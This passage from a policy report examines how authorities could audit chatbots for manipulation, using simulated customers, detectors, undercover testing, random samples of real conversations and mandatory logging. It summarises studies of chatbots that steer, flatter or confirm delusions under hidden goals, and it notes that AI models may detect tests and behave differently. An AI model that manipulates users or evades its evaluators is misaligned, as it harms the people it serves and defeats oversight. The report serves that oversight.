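Yue and colleagues tried to measure that effect by scoring how well the simulated user resisted manipulation and kept its independent judgement. Stronger manipulation went with weaker resistance, with a correlation of −0.89. But GPT-4o played the user in every conversation and also scored both the manipulation and the resistance, so the result may reflect GPT-4o's behaviour more than people's.

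Simulated users also behave unlike real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative and positive in their feedback. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) used 2,790 real sales conversations with known outcomes. After a sales pitch, simulated customers deliberated 75% of the time and real ones 45%. Using several simulators may not solve the problem, since *Wrong Together* (2026) warns that they may agree because of a shared error.

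The best evidence on effects comes from experiments with people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with a chatbot that had a hidden goal, while others read cards arguing for one side. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the chatbot's replies contained manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, when its instructions called for them, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal.

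Yet the chatbot told to manipulate was often no better at changing minds or behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt were even correlated with less change, though they may not have caused it. A benchmark that counts manipulative phrases could therefore rank an ineffective chatbot as more dangerous than an effective one. The researchers also generated conversations with simulated participants, which contained manipulative cues more often than conversations with real people.

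*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch among 1,035 people who sought everyday advice. Scores from four existing automated measures of manipulation did not track how far people's beliefs moved. Language models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but their predictions still left at least three quarters of the variation unexplained.

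Test results from one setting may not apply in another. Akbulut and colleagues found the largest effects in finance and the smallest in health, and participants in India usually responded differently from those in Britain and the United States. So a European authority could not safely rely on an American trial of the same chatbot.

An authority could still use simulated customers to screen many companies' chatbots cheaply, then recruit people to test the few that seem suspicious. Those trials would have to use small stakes, since researchers cannot ethically cause the "significant harm" needed for the AI Act's ban to apply. The authority would need other evidence to show that the same technique does serious damage when customers choose a mortgage.

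### From a suspicious reply to a hidden instruction

People cannot read hundreds of thousands of replies, so large audits need software to score them. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to distinguish exploitative sales talk from ordinary sales talk. The best detector was right 79% of the time when given only the reply and 83% when also given the customer's message. General-purpose language models without this training reached at most 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

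A detector that is 83% accurate cannot settle individual cases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sales pitches exploit the customer, and the detector classifies 83% of each kind correctly. It would flag 83 exploitative pitches and 153 innocent ones, so only about a third of the flagged pitches would be exploitative.

Detector errors matter less when comparing groups, provided that the detector makes the same errors in both. True exploitation rates of 20% and 10% would appear as about 30% and 24%, a smaller but still visible gap. However, the detectors missed more exploitation of vulnerable customers than of their matched twins, possibly because comforting and exploiting someone involve many of the same words. An audit that relied on such a detector would understate how much more often vulnerable customers are exploited.

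Telling whether a push came from the company's instructions or from the model's own habits is even harder. When the assistant had instructions to conceal its goal, detectors trained on open sales instructions scored between 53% and 61%, where guessing would score 50%. Two people who tried it on 50 such replies got 56% and 66% right. Training on several styles of instruction, including concealed ones, raised the detectors' score to 84% on models not used in training, but an auditor will not always have examples of the trick a company is using.

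This is less of an obstacle for an authority than for a researcher, because an authority can demand the company's instructions and the AI Act's ban does not require intent. Test results could also give the AI Office the reasonable grounds it needs for a formal investigation.

### What regulators have tried

Consumer authorities already look for manipulation without waiting for complaints. In a "sweep", officials in several countries check many websites for the same practices over a short period. The European Commission's *Consumer protection* (2023) describes a sweep of 399 online shops by authorities from 23 EU countries, Norway and Iceland. They looked for fake countdown timers, hidden information and designs that lead people towards purchases or subscriptions, and found at least one of these in 148 shops (37%).

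International sweeps in 2024 found even more. Officials from 27 authorities checked 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions, as the FTC announced. Nearly 76% used at least one possible dark pattern, but beSpacific's *Results of Review of Use of Dark Patterns Affecting Subscription Services, Privacy*, which reprints the announcement, notes that the results did not include whether the practices were unlawful. A separate privacy sweep of more than 1,000 websites and apps found deceptive design in nearly all of them, according to OAIC's *GPEN sweep finds majority of websites and mobile apps use deceptive design* (2024). (OAIC is Australia's privacy regulator.)

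Authorities can use these rates to decide where to look next, but the rates do not measure how common illegal manipulation is. The European Commission treats a sweep as the first step and enforcement as the second. After checking social media influencers in one sweep, authorities marked 62% of them for further investigation.

A countdown timer is easier to check than a chatbot because an official can see it on the screen and reload the page to test whether it is fake. *Dark Patterns, Enforcement, and the Emerging Digital Design Acquis* (Leiser and Santos, 2024) reviews about 118 regulatory decisions and concludes that regulators concentrate on tricks in the visible interface and neglect those built into the underlying system. The hardest to detect include tricks in systems whose output can vary even when the input is the same, as a chatbot's usually does. The cases in *Neutralising Deceptive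 Patterns* (Beltrán) fit this account. Several concern cookie banners, and in one the Italian authority fined a marketing company €300,000 for making the consent button prominent and the way to refuse hard to see.

Data protection authorities also investigate together, but not always by testing. In the EDPB's 2025 coordinated action, 32 authorities examined how 764 organisations handled people's requests to delete their data, relying on the organisations' own answers to a questionnaire. Such answers can reveal confusion and poor procedures, but a shop that hides its sponsorship deals from customers might also hide them from the authorities.

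The EDPB's website auditing tool is closer to a test. This free software helps inspectors record what a website does, such as which cookies it places on a visitor's device. It was not designed to hold matched conversations with a chatbot, but a shared tool for that purpose would spare each national authority from building its own and make their results easier to compare.

### Testing under a cover identity

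A company that knows an inspector is using its chatbot can give that inspector a better-behaved version. Authorities therefore need the power to pose as ordinary customers, which some EU laws already give them. Consumer protection authorities can make test purchases under a cover identity when they investigate cross-border breaches. Market surveillance authorities can obtain samples in the same way under the EU's general rules on product safety checks, and the AI Act lets them use this power remotely for AI systems. So an official could open an account with Anna's bookshop under an invented name.

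The GDPR has no equivalent. FRA recommends allowing data protection authorities to collect information under a concealed identity, with appropriate safeguards. It also recommends allowing them to widen an investigation when they discover further possible breaches, which would help an inspector who starts with a chatbot's privacy notice and then finds that the chatbot exploits customers' worries.

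Requiring testers to behave like plausible customers would be a sensible safeguard. An inspector who urges a chatbot to be ruthless learns little about how it treats people who ask for a novel.

Consumer groups test undercover too. Researchers from the British organisation Which? signed up as sellers on Amazon, eBay, Etsy and TikTok Shop and managed to list an illegal heater. The group also sent an electric saw, of a design sold under 33 brand names, to a laboratory, which found a risk of fire and electrocution, according to Nursery Today's *Hundreds of dangerous items sold on online marketplaces* (2025). A buyer could not have seen this danger by looking at the saw.

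### The cars that passed their tests

The Volkswagen scandal is the best-known case of independent testers finding a harm that drivers could not notice. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. The two Volkswagens emitted far more nitrogen oxides than US rules allowed, one of them up to 35 times the limit, yet both had passed the standard laboratory test. Drivers had no reason to complain, because the cars ran well and the pollution mostly affected other people.

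The research group that commissioned the study had hoped to show that diesel cars could be clean. The researchers found the problem because they measured the cars in normal use, without needing a complaint or a suspect. But their measurements did not show the cause. After more than a year of questions from US and Californian regulators, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that its software recognised the laboratory test and reduced emissions for it. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

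AI models may also detect a test and behave differently. The emissions researchers could compare their results with a legal limit, but no law sets a numerical limit for steering by chatbots. Auditors have to supply their own standard of comparison, such as a neutral version of the chatbot or a matched customer, and the company can dispute it.

### Personal treatment, long relationships and updates

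A chatbot may treat customers differently according to what it knows about them. Even ten yes-or-no features, such as whether someone writes late at night, give 1,024 possible profiles. Testing each profile 180 times would take about 184,000 conversations. An auditor can use far fewer by giving each test customer a random mix of the ten features. With 360 conversations, about 180 customers have each feature and 180 do not, so the auditor can estimate the average effect of every feature from the same conversations. But this design could easily miss a chatbot that puts heavy pressure on customers only when they write both late at night and in short sentences.

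New test accounts also lack the history of a real customer. A shop that uses years of purchases to decide whom to steer may have no reason to steer a stranger, and a companion app may not start pleading until its user has become attached. Jiang and colleagues examined single replies, while the conversations in CogManip lasted four turns and those in ImpactBench six. Auditors could keep simulated users active for months. Sending a year's worth of messages in an afternoon would be faster, but it would not reproduce how an app treats someone who returns after a lonely week away.

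Companies can change a chatbot's model or instructions at any time. If an auditor tests the hard-up customers on Monday and the comfortable ones on Friday, an update on Wednesday could create a difference unrelated to the customers' finances. Testing both groups in random order over the same few hours avoids this. The company could still change the chatbot the following week, so the authority would have to repeat at least a small version of the test regularly.

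### Who pays the auditor?

Companies could hire outside auditors to run these tests, which would save public money but give the auditors a reason to please their clients. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this problem in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent checks found that 59% did.

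For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians recheck some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers introduced several changes together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered most.

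A chatbot auditor could favor a client even more easily than a pollution auditor could, because easy test questions or a lenient scoring rule are harder to expose than a false pollution reading. Developers who test their own models have a similar conflict of interest. Akbulut and colleagues work for the company whose model they tested, although they published their testing protocols so others can repeat the work. An AI authority could copy the Gujarat system by charging companies a levy, choosing the auditors itself and rerunning a random sample of their test conversations.

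## Can a sample of real conversations measure harm that nobody reports?

Test conversations can show that a chatbot puts extra pressure on anxious customers, but not how many anxious customers use it or how their conversations really go. To measure how common a harm is, an authority needs a random sample of real conversations.

Random selection gives every conversation the same chance of inclusion, whether or not anyone noticed a problem. Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's million conversations last month were manipulative. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten of them, and an authority that found ten would estimate a rate of about one in 1,000. The estimate is rough, since with ten cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 2,100 to one in 540, but the authority can calculate this margin of error and narrow it with a larger sample. It could not estimate the rate from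 ten complaints, because nobody knows what share of the people harmed noticed, identified the cause and complained.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,499,397 randomly chosen consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so they had access that outside researchers lack.

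They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. A transcript seldom shows what somebody truly values, so the researchers instead rated each conversation's "disempowerment potential", meaning its potential to lead to one of these results, from none to severe. The rates below come from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it.

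| Type of potential | What a severe case looks like | Severe cases | Mild cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 60 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user relies on the chatbot to decide what is right and wrong | 1 in 2,100 | About 1 in 70 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 50 |

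To protect privacy, only software read the conversations. A small model first discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233, or about 7%. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the severity of each remaining conversation and briefly described what the user and the chatbot had done. The software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone.

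Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But Sharma and colleagues point out that, at the observed rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 cases of severe reality distortion potential daily. Rates also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with about 5% for healthcare and under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

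These are not rates of harm. The researchers separately found signs that users had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They consider these figures a probable lower bound, because someone who regrets following the chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

They are also not rates of manipulation. In most of these conversations, the user asked for a verdict or a script and the chatbot supplied it. Anthropic stresses that these users were not passively manipulated. Some of the behaviour comes close, since emphatic flattery can bypass a person's judgement. But Anna's conversation with the bookshop would probably have been rated "none", because the chatbot told her nothing false and she chose the novel herself.

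### Users liked many of the worrying conversations

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues ran their classifiers on more than 500,000 rated conversations. For all three types of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

Users rated conversations well below average when they seemed to have acted on the chatbot's value judgements or followed its plans. Some sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot had written, then returned to say things like "it wasn't me". But users who appeared to have acted on false beliefs, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator, rated their conversations more favourably than average. Most showed no regret and continued to hold the false beliefs.

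The drop in approval partly results from the method, because regret is one of the signs the classifiers detect, and people who express regret are likely to give poor ratings. The finding on value judgements is especially uncertain because the researchers could not find a confirmed example to check that classifier against. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question.

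Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that users will report this kind of harm. A thumbs down is about the easiest complaint to make, since it takes one click and no knowledge of the law. A company that searched only its worst-rated conversations for this harm would miss much of it, and one that trained its chatbot to earn more thumbs up might make the problem worse. An authority that relied on complaints would be more likely to hear from people who regretted a message than from people who had come to believe that their family was spying on them. The mother in Utah who complained to the FTC did so on behalf of a son who still trusted the chatbot.

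### How many conversations to read

If one conversation in 1,000 is manipulative, the chance that a random sample of 3,000 contains at least one is:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If an authority finds no manipulation in n random conversations, the same arithmetic lets it be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 conversations with no manipulation, the rate is probably below one in 1,000. A company with a million conversations a month could still have up to 1,000 manipulative ones.

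In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) used the rule in an audit of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the company that employs most of them. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in all six the chatbot directed the user to crisis services. By the rule of three, fewer than 0.5% (3/600) of all conversations contain a crisis in which the chatbot fails to direct the user to these services.

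That is less reassuring than it sounds, because 99% of the conversations contained no crisis. Six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% among users in danger. A larger part of the audit provides better evidence. Out of 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the company's separate safety software had missed. The chatbot itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of those 80.

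Detecting a harm takes far fewer conversations than measuring how often it occurs. To estimate a rate to within about 20% of its value, an authority needs to find roughly 100 cases. If the harm occurs in one conversation in 1,000, that means sampling 100,000 conversations. Reading them at five minutes each would take over 8,000 hours, so software has to do most of the reading.

### Most of the flags will be wrong

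Suppose a classifier catches 90% of manipulative conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of the others (its specificity). The table shows its results for a million conversations, of which 1,000 are manipulative.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not manipulative | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

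Only about 8% of the flags are correct, compared with about a third in the earlier example of exploitative sales pitches. This classifier is more accurate, but the cases it is meant to detect are a hundred times rarer. An authority that simply counted flags would estimate the rate at 1.1%, about eleven times the true rate.

The Claude study could have the same problem. Its figure for severe reality distortion potential corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the first screening. If Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly rated 1% of the conversations it read as severe, mistakes could account for the whole figure. The researchers compared the model's ratings with a person's for 50 conversations on seven scales. The ratings matched 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time, but 50 conversations are too few to rule out an error rate of 1%.

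Mistakes probably do not explain all the cases, because many of the summaries describe clear ones, such as a chatbot repeatedly confirming that a user is a prophet. The first screening also wrongly discarded about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. More human checking would help, but a larger sample hardly would, because with 1,140 cases the margin of error from sampling is only about 6%.

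### How SHIELD would cope with real conversations

Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, built SHIELD, a detector for a problem closer to manipulation. SHIELD is a language model instructed to check another chatbot's replies for five behaviours: encouraging excessive attachment, violating consent or boundaries, taking part in abusive roleplay, using guilt or other emotional manipulation to prolong a conversation, and discouraging human relationships. When it detects one, it issues a warning.

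The researchers gave 100 prompts to each of five language models, and a psychotherapist on the team judged the replies. Of 498 conversations, 64 (12.9%) contained a concerning reply. SHIELD caught 38 of these (a sensitivity of 59.4%), so 5.2% of all conversations had a concerning reply and no warning. Its specificity was 94.9%, and 63% of its flags were correct.

That last figure depends on how common the problem was in the test, which included many prompts designed to provoke it. If SHIELD performed equally well on a million real conversations, 1,000 of them concerning, it would flag 594 of the concerning ones and about 51,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 87 would be correct.

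However, SHIELD's performance on real conversations is unknown. Language models wrote the test prompts, each conversation consisted of one message and one reply, and a single person judged them all. SHIELD still did better than Llama Guard 4, an existing safety model that flagged none of the 64 conversations when the team tried it in the same role. A company could therefore run an ordinary safety filter on its companion app, find nothing and believe the app was harmless.

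### Correcting the count by hand

An imperfect classifier can still produce a good estimate if people check some of its work. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out a standard correction, which epidemiologists have used for decades:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures in the example, this recovers the right answer:

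(0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001

For rare harms, though, small mistakes in the formula's inputs can cause large errors in the estimate. If the authority assumed a specificity of 99.1% instead of 99%, its estimate would double to 0.2%, and if it assumed 98.9%, the estimate would fall below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that the correction also becomes unstable when the classifier is weak.

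A safer method is to have people review a random sample of the flagged conversations. If they read 1,000 of the 10,890 and confirm 83, the authority can estimate that about 900 of all the flags are correct, with a range of roughly 720 to 1,090. Reviewers must also read some of the conversations that the classifier did not flag. If they read 3,000 of those and find nothing, then by the rule of three there could still be almost 1,000 missed cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.07% to 0.2%. Missed cases are therefore the main source of uncertainty, and reducing it would require reading tens of thousands more conversations.

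Human review can considerably change a model's estimates. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a language model to find signs of vulnerability in 2,977 British police logs. Correcting the results with human review lowered the estimates for all four types of vulnerability, because the model had flagged them too often.

People should also make the final judgement when the software's mistakes follow a pattern. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of online discussions, found that correcting for known error rates did not remove the bias in a model's labels, because the model's errors depended on where a comment fell in the conversation. The bias did not appear in dialogues with chatbots, but an authority would have to check its own classifier for it.

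### What tax and health officials already do

Governments have used random audits for decades to measure wrongdoing that nobody reports. The Medicare reviews that Sparrow criticised, for example, began in 1996 with about 6,000 claims a year, which was enough for a national estimate but not for a breakdown by type of service. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which run the programme, now have independent reviewers check about 37,500. According to CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026), the latest improper payment rate is 6.55%, or $28.83 billion.

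If a doctor fails to send the medical records, the reviewers count the claim as improper. An AI authority could apply the same rule to companies that cannot produce a sampled conversation, so that they would gain nothing by losing embarrassing ones. But the result would then mix missing paperwork with real wrongdoing, and CMS warns that its own figure does not measure fraud.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of tax returns, then statistically adjusts the results for income its auditors failed to find. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that this adjustment nearly doubles the estimate of tax lost when individuals understate what they owe, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. Trained auditors with legal powers may therefore find only about half of the understated tax, and the IRS has not yet analysed why they miss so much. Reviewers looking for subtle steering in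 a transcript could easily do worse.

The results can also guide ordinary enforcement. Johnson notes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that Americans report 99% of their wages correctly, since employers report them too. They misreport about 55% of income that nobody else reports to the IRS. An AI authority could similarly focus its enforcement on relationships and health, where worrying conversations are concentrated.

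A small sample saves work but produces an imprecise estimate. TaxWatch's *Not just vape shops* (2026) reports that Britain's estimate of the corporation tax small businesses fail to pay relies on random audits of just 337 returns. As a result, the estimate ranges from £9 billion to £23 billion, and officials cannot tell how much of the loss comes from fraud and how much from carelessness. Precision depends mostly on the number of returns audited, though TaxWatch emphasises that 337 is a tiny fraction of 5.1 million businesses. A sample of 337 would be almost as imprecise if there were only 50,000 businesses. An AI authority would therefore need hardly a larger sample for a company with a billion conversations than for one with a million.

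### Who draws the sample

Anthropic chose which week of conversations to study, and its own model rated them. There is no sign that the company chose a favourable week, and it published unflattering results. But a company with something to hide could sample conversations just after an update or leave out a troublesome product.

Researchers can avoid depending on the company by asking users to donate their conversations, but then the sample is no longer random. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used 553 transcripts that users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI had chosen to share, 145 of which were suitable for analysis. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined logs from people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Both studies can show in detail what goes wrong, but not how often, because the people in them selected themselves,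 as people who file complaints do.

An authority could draw the sample itself. After the month ended, it would choose conversation numbers at random and require the company to produce the transcripts, if it had kept them. Independent reviewers could read the private transcripts inside the company's systems so that they stayed there. Like the auditors in Gujarat, the reviewers should not depend on the company for their fees.

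The authority also needs some independence. The IRS was due to update its estimate of unpaid tax in the autumn of 2025. Its chief executive has since questioned the figure's usefulness, and the update was still unpublished on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. A government that wanted to attract AI companies might also delay publishing an embarrassing rate of manipulation. Fixing the publication date by law would make a delay harder to excuse.

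### Who decides what counts as manipulation

Every rate depends on a definition, and small changes in its wording can change the rate a great deal. Ben-Zion and colleagues found that SHIELD caught 59% of the concerning conversations when given explicit definitions of the five behaviours, but 30% when given only their names. The researchers also acknowledge that their team was mostly male and European, with backgrounds in psychiatry and neuroscience, and that society has not agreed on what is appropriate for a companion chatbot to say. One user may regard "I missed you" as harmless fun and another as a manipulative lie.

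People often disagree about such cases, and a model's labels can differ from the human majority's. In the study of delusional spirals, one category was a chatbot misrepresenting its own abilities. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on that category was only 0.45 among the human reviewers and 0.08 between the model and the human majority.

A company benefits from a narrow definition, while a campaign group may prefer a broad one. The authority could publish its definition before it draws the sample, have several people judge each difficult case, and report one rate for clear cases and another that includes doubtful ones. Sharma and colleagues published their classifier's instructions, so others can apply the same definition to other chatbots or argue for a different one.

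Even with a good definition, a reviewer who reads one transcript at a time cannot detect some kinds of manipulation. Reviewers of Anna's bookshop, for example, would have to count how often the chatbot favoured the same title across conversations, as an auditor would with test conversations. Medicare has long had a similar problem. CMS acknowledged in 2007 that reviewers who see only random claims often cannot see the billing patterns that would reveal fraud.

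### One evening out of three hundred

Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, for privacy reasons. A companion app might discourage a user from seeing her friends with one gentle sentence each evening for a year. A reviewer who read any one of those conversations would rate it mild at most, although the user might have lost most of her friends by the end of the year.

A chatbot can also look worse than it is when a conversation is read without its context. One of the three Ash conversations that clinicians counted as failures contained no crisis resources, but the user had received them a week earlier and received them again three days later. In another case, a user had invented a code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm, and the safety software did not react when the user later wrote only in that code.

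The rate per conversation does not show how many people are affected. Suppose each user has 500 conversations a year and 0.076% of all conversations are severe. If the severe conversations are spread independently across users, about 32% of users will have at least one in a year. If they come in runs of twenty, fewer than 2% of users will have any, but each of those users will have twenty. An even spread would call for a general change to the chatbot, while runs would call for a way to recognise and help a small number of people in serious trouble.

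To tell these patterns apart, an authority would have to sample users instead of conversations and follow each one over time. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) did this on a small scale with 22 adult volunteers, who talked with a companion chatbot for a month and learned only afterwards what goal it had pursued in each conversation. Reading a year of somebody's private conversations is much more intrusive than reading a single conversation, so an authority might want to ask for consent. But people who agree may differ from those who refuse, and someone who has learned from her chatbot to distrust outsiders seems especially likely to refuse.

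## What would mandatory logging add, and what would it cost?

An authority can sample past conversations, or follow one user over several months, only if the company has kept the records. Mandatory logging is a legal duty to record what a system did and keep the record for inspection. It could preserve evidence that customers never see, but it would also create a store of intimate conversations that other people might want to read, buy or steal.

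### What Anna's transcript leaves out

A transcript is sometimes enough evidence of deception. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips describes asking several companion chatbots in November 2026 whether they were human. One on the app Nastia replied that it was "fully flesh and blood", and a screenshot of that answer proves the deception.

Steering is harder to see. Suppose two bookshops' chatbots send Anna the same reply, word for word. One shop has no stake in what she buys, and its chatbot focuses on one novel because she mentioned a family saga. The other shop earns €4 more on that novel and has instructed its chatbot to favour it. An investigator couldn't distinguish the two cases from the transcripts alone and would need to know what produced each reply.

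| Part of the record | What it would hold for the shop with a stake | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Anna's request and the five descriptions | What she read before choosing |
| Model version | The name, date and settings of the rented model | Which model to use when repeating her request |
| Hidden instructions | An order to favour one title without saying so | That the shop meant to steer her |
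| Commercial objectives | The extra €4 and a monthly sales target | Why it did so, and which other titles to check |
| Personalisation data | A label marking Anna as someone who takes the first suggestion | Whether the shop singled her out |
| Experiments on users | Results for customers with and without the instruction | How many sales the instruction caused |

With this record, an investigator could send Anna's request to the same model 200 times with the instruction and 200 times without it. If the favoured novel got the longest description in 150 of the replies with the instruction and 50 of those without, the instruction clearly changed what the chatbot wrote. The test would not show whether it changed Anna's choice. The test also requires the old model to still be available. The shop only rents the model, so a duty on the shop alone would not stop the developer from withdrawing it.

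The shop's experiments could show whether the instruction changed what customers bought. Suppose the shop used the instruction with a random 50,000 customers and withheld it from another 50,000, and 6,000 people in the first group bought the novel compared with 4,500 in the second. The instruction would have led to about 1,500 extra sales. Salvi and colleagues had to recruit readers to make this kind of comparison, but an authority could get it from the shop's files without reading any conversations.

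Most of the revealing records contain little information about individual customers. One instruction may apply to a million conversations, and an experiment's results may be just a few totals. A law could therefore require companies to keep instructions, objectives, model versions and experimental results for years, but conversations for a much shorter time.

However, the company writes these records itself. Managers can agree on a sales target without writing it down, and a model that learned during training to flatter people can do so without being instructed to. In those cases, conversations and tests would be the main evidence.

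Companion apps and general chatbots should also record what their safety systems did. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes an October 2026 test by the campaign group now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm. The group created four ChatGPT accounts for 13-year-olds, linked each to a parent's account and asked about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Two of the four parent accounts received a warning. OpenAI has trained reviewers who decide whether to contact a parent, but outsiders cannot see which conversations reached the reviewers. A record of alerts and decisions would show whether the software had missed the danger or a reviewer had judged a warning unnecessary.

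### The AI Act's logs are for other systems

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. These include AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and credit, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use.

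Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article has no similar list for conversations, and it doesn't mention hidden instructions or commercial objectives.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even a log of inputs, outputs and model versions is insufficient when people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures arise from confusion about who delegated a task or whether anyone was overseeing it, which a list of outputs does not show. The paper is about workflows, but a log of Anna's conversation would similarly contain the recommendation without the reason for it.

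Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the companies that use a system (European Commission, *Article 26*). The period must suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially data protection law, can change it. Deployers must also monitor the system and report serious incidents.

None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

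An ordinary companion chatbot will probably remain outside them even then. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) state that language-based companions are not specifically high-risk, although one could be if its provider intends it to infer emotions from a user's voice or face. Under the draft, a call-centre system that detects anger in a customer's voice is high-risk, but a companion app that infers from typed messages that its user is lonely generally is not, even though it may gather far more information about her.

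Anna's bookshop is not on the high-risk list either. The ban on harmful manipulation applies to AI systems whether or not they are high-risk, so a company can be subject to the ban without having to keep the records that would help prove a breach. The AI Office can order companies to keep data, but this does not help once they have deleted it.

### Records in finance, on platforms and in companion apps

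Other laws already require companies to record conversations, give access to their data or report on their chatbots. Each covers some of what an investigator would need, but none would give an authority the full record of Anna's recommendation.

| Rules | What companies must record or disclose | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| EU investment rules (MiFID II) | Calls and messages connected with client orders | Since January 2018 |
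| EU Digital Services Act | Data that approved researchers request from very large platforms | Researchers' access to internal data since October 2025 |
| California's companion-chatbot law | Yearly figures on crisis referrals, and safety procedures | In force since January 2026, with reports from July 2027 |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Mainly duties to protect users during conversations | Since 15 July 2026 |

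MiFID II is the closest model for logging conversations. Investment firms must record phone calls and electronic messages that lead to client orders, or are meant to, and keep the records for five years, or seven if a regulator asks. They must tell clients about the recording and provide a copy on request. A bank's chatbot that took an order for shares would very probably fall under this rule.

According to the law's preamble, recording is mainly meant to prove what clients ordered and to detect market abuse, but recordings can also expose mis-selling. The British home-insurance company HomeServe suspended telephone sales in 2011 after outside reviewers found that some of its sales calls fell short of its standards. In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, fined it £30.6 million for failings that included mis-selling. The investment rules didn't cover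 these insurance sales, and one case doesn't show how often recordings uncover bad advice. A recorded call also reveals more about how a human seller pressured a customer than a transcript of Anna's chat would reveal about the shop's instructions.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets approved researchers study a platform's internal data if their work concerns large-scale risks in the EU. This access covers only platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers could therefore ask for data on a shopping assistant built into Amazon's store, but not on a small bookshop's chatbot. They can also study only the data that the platform has kept. A platform can ask the authority to change a request that would expose trade secrets, and it might well claim that its assistant's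 sales instructions are trade secrets.

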